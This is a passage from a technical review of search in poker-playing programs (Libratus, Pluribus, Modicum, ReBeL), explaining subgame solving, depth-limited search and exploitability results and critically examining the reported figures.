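| Estimates, distributional | 119.4 | 87.8 | 74.4 |
| Estimates, distributional, reach | 116.8 | 85.8 | 72.6 |
| Estimates, distributional, reach, undivided gifts | 113.3 | 83.2 | 70.7 |

The figures for the small flop game are probably ten times too low. Brown and Sandholm later reported the exploitability of its blueprint with the finest buckets as 91.3, not 9.13, and their later results for search are also ten times higher. If only that column were wrong, the finest blueprint would be more exploitable than the coarsest, so the error probably affects all three columns. Comparisons between methods within a column stay the same. But with the higher figures, the one blueprint that unsafe solving made worse would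 also be the least exploitable of the nine.

In every test, search with the method in the last row removed 77% to 89% of the blueprint's exploitability. Most of the improvement over older safe methods came from the estimates. In the turn game with 20,000 buckets, exploitability after resolving was 252 mbb/h with strict limits and 76 mbb/h with estimates. Plain estimates did worse than strict limits only in the large flop game with the finest buckets, and the distributional method corrected that.

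Reach solving with properly divided gifts improved on maxmargin by only 0.4% to 7%. Each gift is divided among 1,755 different flops, counted after merging equivalent suits, and many of them don't benefit from their share while others would benefit from a much larger one. Undivided gifts improved on maxmargin by 3% to 40%. In one flop game, multiplying the gifts by about 1,000 gave the best results, but multiplying them by 100,000 made the program more exploitable than it was without gifts.

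Unsafe solving had the lowest exploitability of any method in the small flop game with 2,000 and 30,000 buckets. The method in the last row was less exploitable than unsafe solving in the other seven tests, though by less than 4% in two of them. Its main advantage is that it avoided unsafe solving's one very poor result, in the large flop game with the finest buckets.

These experiments are among the most direct comparisons of play with and without search, because both use the same blueprint and the exploitability figures are exact. They also show that search can greatly reduce the storage needed. In the turn game, search with 200 buckets had an exploitability of 113 mbb/h, a third of that of the 20,000-bucket blueprint without search. In the flop games, search with 200 buckets was nearly as good as a 30,000-bucket blueprint without search.

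However, a complete table without buckets was also possible. It would need 1.1 gigabytes for the small flop game, 4 for the large one and 35 for the turn game, and could bring exploitability close to zero without any search. Search therefore corrected errors caused by compressing the table. A program needs this correction in full no-limit hold'em, where a complete table is impossible. The experiments don't test how well search works when it has to stop early and rely on a value network.

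### Solving again after an unexpected bet

Nested subgame solving deals with bets that the blueprint leaves out. When the opponent makes such a bet, Libratus adds it to the game and solves everything that can follow, then does the same after the next unfamiliar bet. DeepStack's continual re-solving is similar. Libratus tries to hold each opponent hand to the value of the best action in the blueprint, so that the opponent gains nothing from choosing an unusual size.

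Brown and Sandholm compared this with bet translation in a flop game that allows bets of half, three-quarters or all of the pot. The program's stored strategy covers every hand but leaves out the three-quarter-pot bet, which the opponent can still make. Bet translation treats that bet as one of the two neighboring sizes, chosen at random.

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
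| Translation | 1,465 |
| Resolving | 150.2 |
| Reach-maxmargin, starting before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe, starting before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | 122.0 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 119.1 |

With translation, leaving out one bet size made the program about twice as exploitable as a player who always folds, even though the blueprint included a smaller and a larger size. Every form of search reduced this exploitability by about 90% or more. These results strongly support the explanation for why Full Cards lost so much to LBR when LBR used unfamiliar bets.

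Unsafe solving was not clearly worse than safe solving here. Unsafe solving has to start before the unfamiliar bet, because the blueprint doesn't give the probability of the opponent making that bet with each hand. Reach-maxmargin did no better than unsafe solving when both started there, but its exploitability was 20% lower when it started after the bet. Some of the remaining 119 mbb/h may arise because the program never makes a three-quarter-pot bet itself.

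### The same blueprint in full no-limit hold'em

Brown and Sandholm could not calculate exploitability for the full game, so they tested the parts of Libratus in matches against Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the 2016 competition. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with adjusted probabilities | 18 ± 21 |
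| With search, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
| With search, as in the match against humans | 63 ± 28 |

Search improved the result by 71 mbb/h, with a margin of error of about 32. Nearly all of this gain remained when Libratus used only bets that Baby Tartanian8 had stored, so little of it came from forcing Baby Tartanian8 to translate bets.

The adjustment in the second row removes low-probability actions from the last two rounds, since these may be in the strategy only because training stopped too early. It improved the result by 26 mbb/h, although the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain this. Brown and Sandholm write that such adjustments make a strategy more exploitable because it becomes more predictable. Match results can miss this effect. The full program did not use the adjustment on the turn and river.

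### The 2017 match

Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, specialists in the heads-up game. They shared $200,000 in prize money. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest of his share depended on how much better he did than the worst of the four. To reduce the effect of luck, two of them received the cards that Libratus held against the other two.

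Libratus won by 147 mbb/h, about three times what professionals consider a sizable margin. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, treating the hands as independent, which is only roughly true because both sides adapted during the match. All four players lost, with losses calculated from their chip totals ranging from about 29 mbb/h for Kim to 293 for Les. Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, had lost an 80,000-hand match against four professionals by 91 mbb/h in 2015, according to the slides for Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*.

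According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *CMU Group Describes “Superhuman” Poker AI in Science* (2017), Libratus used the center's Bridges system both to compute its strategy and to play. Building Libratus took more than 15 million core-hours, or about 1,700 core-years, nearly twice as much as Cepheus needed. The match used another 4 million core-hours.

This match is better evidence of strength against skilled humans than DeepStack's match. The players specialized in this form of poker, each played ten times as many hands as DeepStack's opponents, and had almost three weeks to look for weaknesses. The match still provides little evidence about exploitability, because the players could not see the stored strategy and the program repaired some of the gaps they found.

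### No exploitability figure for the full program

Brown and Sandholm report no LBR result or other estimate of exploitability for Libratus as a whole, and no one else appears to have published one. They released pseudocode but not the program, because people play this form of poker for money online. They also licensed the technology exclusively to Strategic Machine, a company in which they have a stake. Outside researchers therefore can't easily measure its exploitability themselves.

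Libratus and DeepStack have no test in common. DeepStack beat LBR, but its developers did not report matches against the leading competition programs. Libratus beat the best of those programs, but there is no LBR result for it. Their margins against humans are not comparable either, because Libratus faced much stronger players.

A perfect opponent would probably gain most from Libratus in the first two rounds, where it still translates bets. Its blueprint has far more bet sizes in those rounds than the blueprint in the nested solving experiment, so the loss should be smaller than 1,465 mbb/h, but nobody has measured it. Because Libratus added to its blueprint overnight, its exploitability may have changed from one day of the match to the next.

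### Brown's estimate of what search was worth

In Stanford's recorded lecture *Strategic Games*, Brown recalls that his early poker programs answered almost instantly from a table, while professionals sometimes thought for minutes about a hard decision. He then tested how much a program would gain from computing during play, and concluded that adding this search was equivalent to making the stored model about 100,000 times larger.

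The estimate comes from a graph of exploitability against the number of buckets. In the lecture, Brown says that 100 times as many buckets cut exploitability by about half, while search cut it by a factor of about seven. He then extended the line for play without search until it reached the same level. Seven is about 2.8 halvings, so at 100 times the size per halving, the table would have to grow by

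100^2.8 ≈ 400,000

The figure of 100,000 is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because small changes in the inputs change it a lot. If search had cut exploitability by a factor of five, the estimate would be about 45,000.

Brown credits the graph to the 2017 experiments and describes the game only as "medium-sized". The turn game is the best match, since increasing the number of buckets from 200 to 20,000 halved the blueprint's exploitability in that game. Search reduced exploitability by a factor of 4.9 to 6.0. By the same extrapolation, a blueprint without search would need about 44,000 to 180,000 times as many buckets to achieve that reduction, depending on the starting point.

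But the straight line cannot continue that far from the finest blueprint, because the turn game has only 55 million different hands in its last round. A table with 2,800 times as many buckets as the finest blueprint would keep all of them separate, and a good enough solution would have almost no exploitability. In the flop games, where adding buckets reduced exploitability much faster, the same calculation from the finest blueprints shows search to be equivalent to a table only about 40 to 60 times as large.

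Brown's estimate also measures table size, not training time. It shows that enlarging a coarse table can be a very inefficient way to match search, but the exact multiple depends on the game and on how detailed the table already is. The estimate can't be applied to a neural network, which has no buckets and may generalize between hands differently.

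## Pluribus: six players and no agreed measure of exploitability

DeepStack and Libratus each faced one opponent at a time. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook in 2019, plays six-player no-limit hold'em, the most popular form of the game. It searches during play and has beaten professionals. But nobody knows how exploitable it is, partly because researchers have not agreed on how to define exploitability for more than two players.

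### What an equilibrium no longer guarantees

In one three-player game, each player chooses heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1 chip. If all three match, nobody pays. All three players tossing fair coins is an equilibrium, since either choice then averages zero. Everyone choosing heads is also an equilibrium, as is everyone choosing tails.

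Suppose two players follow the tails equilibrium and the third follows the heads equilibrium. The third player loses 2 chips every round, even though each player's strategy belongs to an equilibrium. Tossing a coin is safer, but the third player still loses an average of 1 chip per round if the other two always make the same choice. No strategy has a better worst case, so unlike in two-player poker, a player can lose on average even with the safest strategy. The other two can cause this loss without conspiring if they both happen to prefer heads.

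Brown and Sandholm (2019) illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player calculates an equilibrium separately, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced.

Researchers can still measure how far a whole set of strategies, one for each player, is from equilibrium. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* defines exploitability as the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. This measure and NashConv are both zero for the three coin tossers, although each would lose 1 chip a round if the other two switched to heads. The measures describe the whole set of strategies and do not limit how much one player can lose.

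Equilibria are also hard to find. In three-player Kuhn poker with a five-card deck, each player has only 20 information sets, yet the same paper reports that no known exact algorithm can solve it. One program solved the four-card version in 1.1 seconds but could not solve the five-card version in eight hours. CFR is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. In the five-card game, it improved quickly for several hundred passes and then became significantly worse.

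Brown and Sandholm therefore didn't aim for an equilibrium. Their goal was a program that consistently beats people, including elite professionals.

### A cheap blueprint

Pluribus starts from a blueprint that it learned by playing against copies of itself. Computing the blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server (12,400 core-hours), which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost about $144 to rent. Libratus needed more than a thousand times as much computation.

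The blueprint is correspondingly coarse after the first betting round, with only 200 buckets of hands per round. Each bucket covers an average of 6,434 different hands on the flop and about 12 million on the river. Pluribus relies on the blueprint mainly in the first round, where the blueprint keeps all hands separate and includes many bet sizes. From the flop onward, Pluribus always searches. It also searches in the first round if an opponent's raise is more than one big blind away from every bet size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain. It translates any other first-round raise that isn't in the blueprint to a size that is.

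Each additional player makes the search tree much larger, so Pluribus, unlike Libratus, often has to stop searching before the end of the hand and estimate what follows.

### Several values at the edge of the search

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show why search fails in a game with hidden information if each position where the search stops has a single value. Any win or loss involving scissors counts double. Player 1 moves first but keeps the move secret. The table gives player 1's winnings.

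| Player 1's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Each of player 1's moves is then worth zero on average. If player 1 searches one move ahead and uses these equilibrium values, all three moves look equally good, and so does every mixture of them. The search may return "always rock", which loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper.

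The single values assume that player 2 will keep to the equilibrium whatever player 1 does. Brown and colleagues instead let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game, called continuation strategies, when the search reaches its edge. In this game they could be always rock, always paper and always scissors. If player 1 chooses the three moves with probabilities r, p and s, the average winnings are:

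- p − 2s against rock
- 2s − r against paper
- 2r − 2p against scissors

The search now looks for the mixture with the best worst-case result. That is the 40-40-20 mixture, which makes all three results zero, while any other mixture makes at least one negative. The opponent must choose without knowing player 1's move, as in the real game.

The method depends on giving the opponent the right strategies to choose from. If the opponent could choose only rock or paper, the search would play paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%. This appears to win 0.4 per round, but it loses 1.6 per round to an opponent who plays scissors.

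Brown and colleagues proved that the method can recover an equilibrium exactly if the searcher has followed that equilibrium so far. The proof requires the value of every endpoint of the search against every deterministic opponent strategy, and limits on the opponent's winnings like those in safe solving. A poker program doesn't have the exact equilibrium, values or limits, so it uses its blueprint in place of the equilibrium and considers only a few opponent strategies. The opponent chooses among these separately at each information set at the edge of the search, so ten strategies at 100 information sets give 10^100 combinations.

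The method is also cheaper than DeepStack's, because the value of an endpoint under each continuation strategy stays the same throughout the search.

### Exploitability and match results with two players

Brown and colleagues measured the effect on exploitability in a two-player no-limit game that ends after the flop betting. The first player opens with a bet of three-quarters of the pot, but the second player's stored strategy includes only half-pot and pot-sized bets. The second player searches to the end of the first round, then solves the next round with a safe method.

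With one value per endpoint, search was more exploitable than translating the bet to one of the stored sizes. With more values it became much less exploitable than translation, and with 16 its exploitability was close to that of a strategy that had included the bet from the start. Solving to the end of the game would have been slightly better, but the tree would have been about 10,000 times larger. This experiment tests the response to only one bet, but it shows that search can increase exploitability if it uses the wrong kind of value at its endpoints.

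The same researchers built Modicum, a program for full two-player no-limit hold'em. Its strategy took 700 core-hours to compute, compared with about 250,000 for Slumbot and 2 million for Baby Tartanian8. It plays on a four-core processor at about 20 seconds per hand. Modicum uses ten continuation strategies at the end of the first round and four at the end of the second, and it solves the turn and river to the end of the hand. The table gives its results in mbb/h with 95% confidence intervals.

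| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per endpoint | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Search improved the result against Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/h, with a margin of error of about 14. Most of this gain came from search with one value, which had been more exploitable than translation in the smaller game. This may be partly because Modicum needs no estimates on the turn and river, and partly because Baby Tartanian8 plays from a fixed table and does not look for weaknesses in Modicum's search. Using several values added 16 mbb/h against Baby Tartanian8 and 12 against Slumbot, but the gain against Slumbot is within the margin of error.

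Brown and colleagues think Modicum is probably far less exploitable than either opponent. They base this on the smaller game and report no measurement of Modicum's exploitability in the full game.

### How Pluribus searches

Pluribus uses four continuation strategies. One is the blueprint, and the other three each multiply the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version that favors folding folds about 56% of the time.

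Every player still in the hand, including Pluribus, chooses among these four strategies. In Modicum, only the opponent had a choice. In *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain that this gave the opponent too much power and made the program play too cautiously.

When more than two players reach the flop, Pluribus searches only until the turn card or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. In later rounds, or with only two players on the flop, it searches to the end of the hand. It keeps every hand separate in the current round and groups hands into 500 buckets in each later round.

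These searches are unsafe because they assume the opponents have followed the strategies Pluribus calculated for them. Brown and Sandholm found that safe methods tend to do worse in matches. Unsafe search is also about four times faster at a six-player table, since players fold most hands immediately and the solver can skip any hand with zero probability.

To reduce the risk, Pluribus starts each search at the beginning of the current betting round rather than at its latest decision. The simulated opponents can then change their earlier actions in that round, while Pluribus keeps its own past actions fixed for the hand it holds. Brown and Sandholm cite their earlier two-player experiments, in which unsafe solving that started just after a public card usually had low exploitability but failed severely in one case.

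Pluribus also plays the strategy from the last pass of each search, not the average across passes. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this could increase exploitability but consider the strategy too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice. They did not test Pluribus with and without search, because measuring the effect of each new technique would have been too expensive.

### The matches against professionals

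Pluribus played professionals in two formats. Everyone started each hand with 100 big blinds. In the first format, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals shared $50,000 according to their results.

Pluribus won by 48 mbb/h after AIVAT's correction for luck, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate for six-player poker. For comparison, a player who always folds would lose 250 mbb/h, because each player pays both blinds once every six hands. Their one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.028, but the two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/h. The evidence that Pluribus was better is therefore moderate, and the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

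Including the 13 extra hands that the professionals played would have raised the result from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/h. Those hands were therefore worth about 33 big blinds to Pluribus, even after the correction. Facebook AI (2019) announced the result with a p-value of 0.021, about what the test would give with the extra hands included.

Kim and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation in the AIVAT* that Pluribus lost chips over the 10,000 hands. The positive result depends on AIVAT, which reduced the variance by a factor of about nine. Without it, the standard error would have been around 75 mbb/h, so a program with a true advantage of 48 mbb/h could easily lose chips.

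AIVAT is unbiased only if researchers choose its estimates of each situation's value before they look at the hands. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule with the Pluribus data. One set of estimates made every player appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/h, which is impossible because the winnings must add up to zero. Other sets made each player look like a significant winner or a significant loser. Kim and Sandholm say that the original Pluribus result was correct and that their experiment was only a warning about how AIVAT could go wrong.

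In the second format, each professional played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The third match finished too late for the paper, so its result comes from Facebook AI.

| Professional | Result against Pluribus (mbb/h) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | −40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson | −25 | 20 |
| Linus Loeliger | −5 | 10 |

Their average loss was 23 mbb/h. According to Facebook AI, many people consider Loeliger the best player in the world at this form of poker, and his result is consistent with breaking even.

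The format with one professional against five copies of Pluribus is closer to a test of exploitability than the other format. Six copies of Pluribus would average zero against each other, so a professional's true win rate against five copies is a lower bound on what one player could gain by playing differently. All three professionals lost, so their results give no useful bound, just as LBR gives none when it loses to a program.

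Neither format tested collusion. Brown and Sandholm asked the professionals not to collude, and the copies of Pluribus could not collude intentionally because they play a fixed strategy and do not know who their opponents are. The matches are good evidence that Pluribus can compete with strong professionals who play independently, but they don't show how much it would lose to someone who knew its strategy, or to several opponents working together.

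### Checking a re-solved strategy with several players

In *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (November 2026), Li and Huang gave the first safety guarantee for subgame solving with three or more independent players. They measure the gap, the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone.

The two-player guarantee relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. With three players, a new strategy can move chips between the opponents. Suppose player 1 switches to an action that takes 1 chip from player 2 and gives it to player 3. Player 2 could avoid the loss by also switching, and player 1 would then pay player 3. The gap has risen from 0 to 1 because player 2 can now gain 1 chip by changing strategy. A check on player 2 alone would miss this, since player 2's best possible result in the subgame has not improved, but a check on player 3 would detect it.

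Li and Huang proved that

new gap ≤ old gap + A + M + Θ + ε

The four added terms are:

- A, the most that the re-solving player could gain in the subgame while the others keep to the blueprint
- M, the total extra amount that the opponents could win in the subgame by each replying perfectly to the new strategy, compared with what the blueprint gave them
- Θ, the most that the players' total winnings could change, which is zero in poker unless the house takes a share of the pot
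- ε, the part of A that the new strategy fails to win

A program can calculate this bound on the increase after it re-solves, and keep its blueprint if the bound is too high. The guarantee covers one player changing strategy in one subgame at a time, while everyone else keeps to the blueprint. It also requires exact best responses to the end of the game. Li and Huang write that programs such as Pluribus could use the check directly, but their theorem does not cover searches that stop early, which Pluribus uses whenever three or more players reach the flop. They call this gap the main open problem.

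A larger gap does not always mean that the re-solving player is easier to beat. Suppose player 2 can win 1 chip from player 1 by ending a two-player game but mistakenly continues, and player 1 then mistakenly turns down a free chip from player 2. Each could gain 1 chip by correcting their own mistake, so the gap is 1. If re-solving corrects player 1's mistake, player 2 loses 1 chip by continuing and could gain 2 chips by ending the game instead. The gap rises to 2, but player 1 still loses at most 1 chip.

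Li and Huang tested the check in three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, using blueprints of varying quality. They counted an update as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. The range-weighted gadget chooses starting hands according to every player's range, as unsafe solving and Pluribus do.

| Game | Method | Harmful updates | Updates the check accepted | Median change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
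| Kuhn | Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% | +0.0620 |
| Kuhn | Standard resolving gadget | 29% | 41% | +0.0096 |
| Kuhn | Range-weighted gadget | 20% | 43% | +0.0016 |
| Leduc | Best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% | 0.0000 |
| Leduc | Standard resolving gadget | 2% | 86% | 0.0000 |
| Leduc | Range-weighted gadget | 2% | 87% | 0.0000 |

The check accepted no harmful updates, as the theorem guarantees, but it also rejected many harmless ones. With the standard gadget in Kuhn poker, 71% of updates were harmless and the check accepted only 41%. The re-solving player won more on average against the blueprint opponents with every method, but the median update did not bring the table closer to equilibrium.

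The range-weighted gadget did at least as well as the standard one in both three-player games, which mildly supports Pluribus's choice of unsafe search. But these games are tiny, and the gadgets become slow as players are added. In six-player Kuhn poker, which has a seven-card deck, re-solving one subgame took about 170 minutes, while the check took less than 30 seconds. Both gadgets produced harmful updates 36% of the time.

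## ReBeL and Student of Games: training with the search that is used in play

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus used different methods to prepare and to play. DeepStack's networks learned from random situations, while Libratus and Pluribus started from blueprints computed without search. In chess and Go, AlphaZero used search in both training and play. Its searches produced training data for its network, and the improved network made later searches better. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBeL, which does the same in two-player games with hidden information.

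### Public belief states

AlphaZero's network evaluates a board position, but a poker position has no defined value without both players' ranges, meaning the probability of each private hand for each player. ReBeL therefore evaluates public belief states, which combine these ranges with everything both players can see.

Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose the players can't see their own cards, which a referee holds for them. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with every possible card, which makes 156 numbers. The referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for that card. Since both players heard the announcement, they can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card.

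Neither player knows anything that the other doesn't, so this is a game of perfect information, like chess. A position consists of the betting so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. The game is strategically the same as the original, provided that both players know each other's strategies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a value network for such games must take both players' ranges as input.

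In a two-player zero-sum game, a public belief state has only one value, but a single hand within it may have several. Suppose player 1 sees how a coin has landed and player 2 guesses, winning 1 chip from player 1 if right and paying 1 chip if wrong. If the coin is heads with probability p, player 2 does best to guess the likelier side, and the position is worth −|2p − 1| to player 1. At p = 1/2 this is zero, and any way of guessing is optimal for player 2. If player 2 says heads with probability q, heads is worth 1 − 2q to player 1 and tails is worth 2q − 1. These values depend on q, although their average is always zero.

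CFR needs the values of individual hands, so ReBeL's value network learns to predict these. When there are several equilibria, its predictions depend on which ones the solver found during training.

### The training loop

ReBeL learns by playing hands against itself. Each hand goes through the following steps:

1. ReBeL builds a search tree from the current public belief state. In hold'em, the tree runs to the end of the betting round.
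2. It runs CFR on this tree and, like DeepStack, evaluates the value network at the edge again on every pass.
3. It averages the values of the starting hands over all the passes and stores the result as a training example for the value network. The average strategies in the tree can serve as examples for a second network, the policy network, which predicts how the solver will play.
4. It picks one pass at random and follows that pass's strategies to the edge of the tree. To make the training data more varied, one player takes a random action a quarter of the time.
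5. It starts again from the belief state it has reached, and continues until the hand ends.

The random choice in the fourth step matters because CFR needs accurate values on every pass, including early ones where the strategies are still poor. If ReBeL always followed the finished solution, the network would never be trained on the ranges that occur on earlier passes.

The value network starts with random weights, so its first estimates are useless. But on the river the search tree reaches the end of the hand, so CFR uses the real payoffs. The network can learn these values first, which gives better training examples for the turn. Accuracy then spreads back toward the start of the hand, though errors can spread the same way. ReBeL's network has to learn values for six stages of a hand, compared with three for DeepStack, because ReBeL never searches beyond the current round.

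Training ReBeL took far more computation than playing with it. Brown and colleagues generated the data for full no-limit hold'em on 90 machines with eight graphics processors each, and the network trained on about 4.5 billion examples, counting repeats. During play, ReBeL runs CFR on a single processor thread, averaging less than two seconds per hand and taking at most five seconds for a decision. It uses no card buckets, but people chose its list of at most nine actions. If an opponent bets a size outside the list, ReBeL adds that bet to the tree.

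### Safe play from a random pass

During training, ReBeL plays both sides and has access to both strategies. Against a real opponent, it has access only to its own, so the opponent's range is uncertain. DeepStack handles this by storing a limit on the value of each opponent hand and solving with a gadget game. ReBeL instead repeats its training procedure during play, without stored limits or a gadget game. It picks a random CFR iteration, assumes that both players have followed the strategies from that iteration, and searches from the resulting ranges.

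This resembles unsafe solving, but the random choice makes it safe on average. In the earlier biased matching pennies game, player 1 wins 1 for matching player 2's hidden heads or 2 for matching tails. Each player chooses heads two-thirds of the time in equilibrium, but unsafe solving could make player 1 choose heads every time.

Suppose ReBeL is player 1 and first runs 900 passes of CFR on player 2's choice. The simulated player 2 chooses heads slightly more than two-thirds of the time on 600 passes, and slightly less than two-thirds of the time on the other 300. ReBeL picks one pass at random and finds its best reply to that pass's strategy. That reply is always heads for the 600 passes and always tails for the 300, so ReBeL chooses heads with probability 2/3.

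CFR pushes the replies toward this split. If the replies were heads more than two-thirds of the time, player 2 would lose less by choosing tails. CFR would then make player 2 choose heads less often, and tails would become the better reply on later passes.

Brown and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method. If the value network's error is at most δ at every belief state on the edge of a search, and each search runs T passes, the proof gives

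exploitability ≤ C₁δ + C₂/√T

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the game. (The theorem as printed also multiplies the second term by δ. This appears to be a slip, since a perfect value network would then make a single pass of CFR sufficient.) The two terms have the same meaning as in DeepStack's bound.

The guarantee holds on average over the random choice of pass. In a particular hand, ReBeL may act on a very poor strategy, and an opponent who knew which pass it had picked could exploit it. The theorem assumes that the opponent knows the algorithm but not its random numbers. To pick very poor strategies less often, ReBeL uses a version of CFR that gives later passes more weight. With 100 passes, this lowers the chance of picking the first one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,050.

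A second theorem covers training. The value network's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, assuming unlimited training and an idealized network that stores the latest value for every belief state it has encountered. The theorem doesn't establish how accurate a real network will be.

### Why the search has to stay the same

Schmid objects that ReBeL's method assumes the search during play matches the search in training, which makes it hard to give the program more time or a deeper tree for a difficult decision. Brown and colleagues write that their result applies regardless of how the value network was trained. But their theorem requires a network trained to convergence by the same procedure, which supports Schmid's reading.

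The coin game suggests why a mismatch could cause harm. Suppose the solver used in training guesses heads half the time when p = 1/2, so the network learns that heads and tails are both worth zero to player 1. If a different solver used in play always guesses heads, tails is worth 1 chip to player 1. Any earlier decision that relied on the network's value of zero may then be wrong, even though both solvers found an exact equilibrium of the guessing game. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* makes the related point that, for search in general, the same kind of consistency with an equilibrium can give a weaker worst-case guarantee in a game with hidden information than in a game like chess.

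A search that differs from the one used in training may also reach ranges that were rare in training. Brown and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid the older safe methods during play, since the gadgets in those methods can lead to such ranges.

### Exact exploitability in smaller games

Brown and colleagues measured ReBeL's exploitability exactly in liar's dice. Players roll dice in secret and take turns making higher bids on how many dice show a certain face, until one challenges the last bid. ReBeL searched two actions ahead. The table compares it with a tabular solver of the same kind run on the whole game. Each search and each full-game solution used 1,024 passes.

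| Method | One five-sided die each | One six-sided die each | Two three-sided dice each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, whole game | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| CFR, whole game | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReBeL with fictitious play | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| ReBeL with CFR | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |

If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an exploitability of 0.024 is a net loss of 2.4 games in a hundred. ReBeL with CFR was roughly 8 to 15 times as exploitable as CFR on the whole game. In games this small, a complete table is still better than learned values and search.

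ReBeL's true exploitability may be lower than these figures. Its strategy is an average over random choices, which Brown and colleagues estimated from 1,024 runs of the program. A perfect opponent can exploit any chance imbalance in such a sample. For example, a player who tosses a fair coin in ordinary matching pennies has an exploitability of zero. If researchers estimated this strategy from 1,024 tosses, its exploitability would appear to be about 0.025 on average, because heads and tails rarely come up equally often. ReBeL's runs vary less than coin tosses if the strategies are mixed, but sampling could still account for a substantial part of the reported figures.

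The other test used turn endgame hold'em, a form of no-limit hold'em in which both players automatically check or call until the turn. It has about 2 × 10^11 information sets. Brown and colleagues trained ReBeL on all public cards but measured exploitability for only one set of four public cards, with fixed stacks and bet sizes, to keep the calculation feasible. ReBeL was about as exploitable as the strategy tabular CFR produces after 125 iterations on the whole endgame. Strong poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations.

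In the same endgame, Brown and colleagues used the same type of search but varied the source of its values. They tried exact values, a network trained by self-play, the same method with a policy network added, and a network trained on random ranges. The network trained on random ranges failed to learn anything useful. This supports ReBeL's way of choosing training situations, but it doesn't show that DeepStack's training failed, because DeepStack's developers designed its random ranges to be more realistic and simplified them with card buckets.

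The policy network gives CFR a better starting point. ReBeL calculates the best response to the predicted strategy, then scales up the resulting regrets as if CFR had already run 15 passes. Search still makes the final decision. The policy network could choose actions without search, but Brown and colleagues do not report its exploitability or match results when it does. Their experiments therefore show how much search depends on good values, but not how much it improves on the learned policy.

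### Results in full no-limit hold'em

The table shows ReBeL's results in full no-limit hold'em alongside those of two earlier programs, in mbb/h with margins of one standard error.

| Opponent | ReBeL | Libratus | Modicum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 45 ± 5 | – | 11 ± 5 |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 9 ± 4 | 63 ± 14 | 6 ± 3 |
| Dong Kim | 165 ± 69 | 29 ± 78 | – |
| LBR | 881 ± 94 | – | – |

Kim had lost the least of the four professionals who played Libratus. The result against ReBeL is a corrected estimate from 7,500 hands, with a 95% interval of about 30 to 300 mbb/h. It is good evidence that ReBeL was the stronger player, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Kim's pay also stopped falling once the loss reached 50 mbb/h, so Kim had little financial reason to limit losses beyond that point.

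The match results don't establish whether ReBeL is stronger than Libratus. Libratus did 54 mbb/h better against Baby Tartanian8, which is well outside the margin of error. ReBeL did 136 mbb/h better against Kim, but the standard error of that difference is about 104.

In ReBeL's LBR test, LBR had to call in the first two rounds, then could fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. Moravčík and colleagues used the same settings when DeepStack beat LBR by 383 mbb/h, so the two figures are comparable as match results. LBR clearly lost more to ReBeL but, as with Supremus, the larger loss is not evidence that ReBeL is less exploitable.

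ReBeL's guarantee does not cover the hold'em program in the table, because that program uses a modified search. In ordinary CFR, the average strategy converges, while the strategies on individual passes may keep changing widely. A range that averages 50% strong hands could be 90% strong hands on one pass and 10% on the next, and the value network has to be accurate for both. The modified search instead gives the network the ranges from the average strategy so far, which change less and less as CFR runs.

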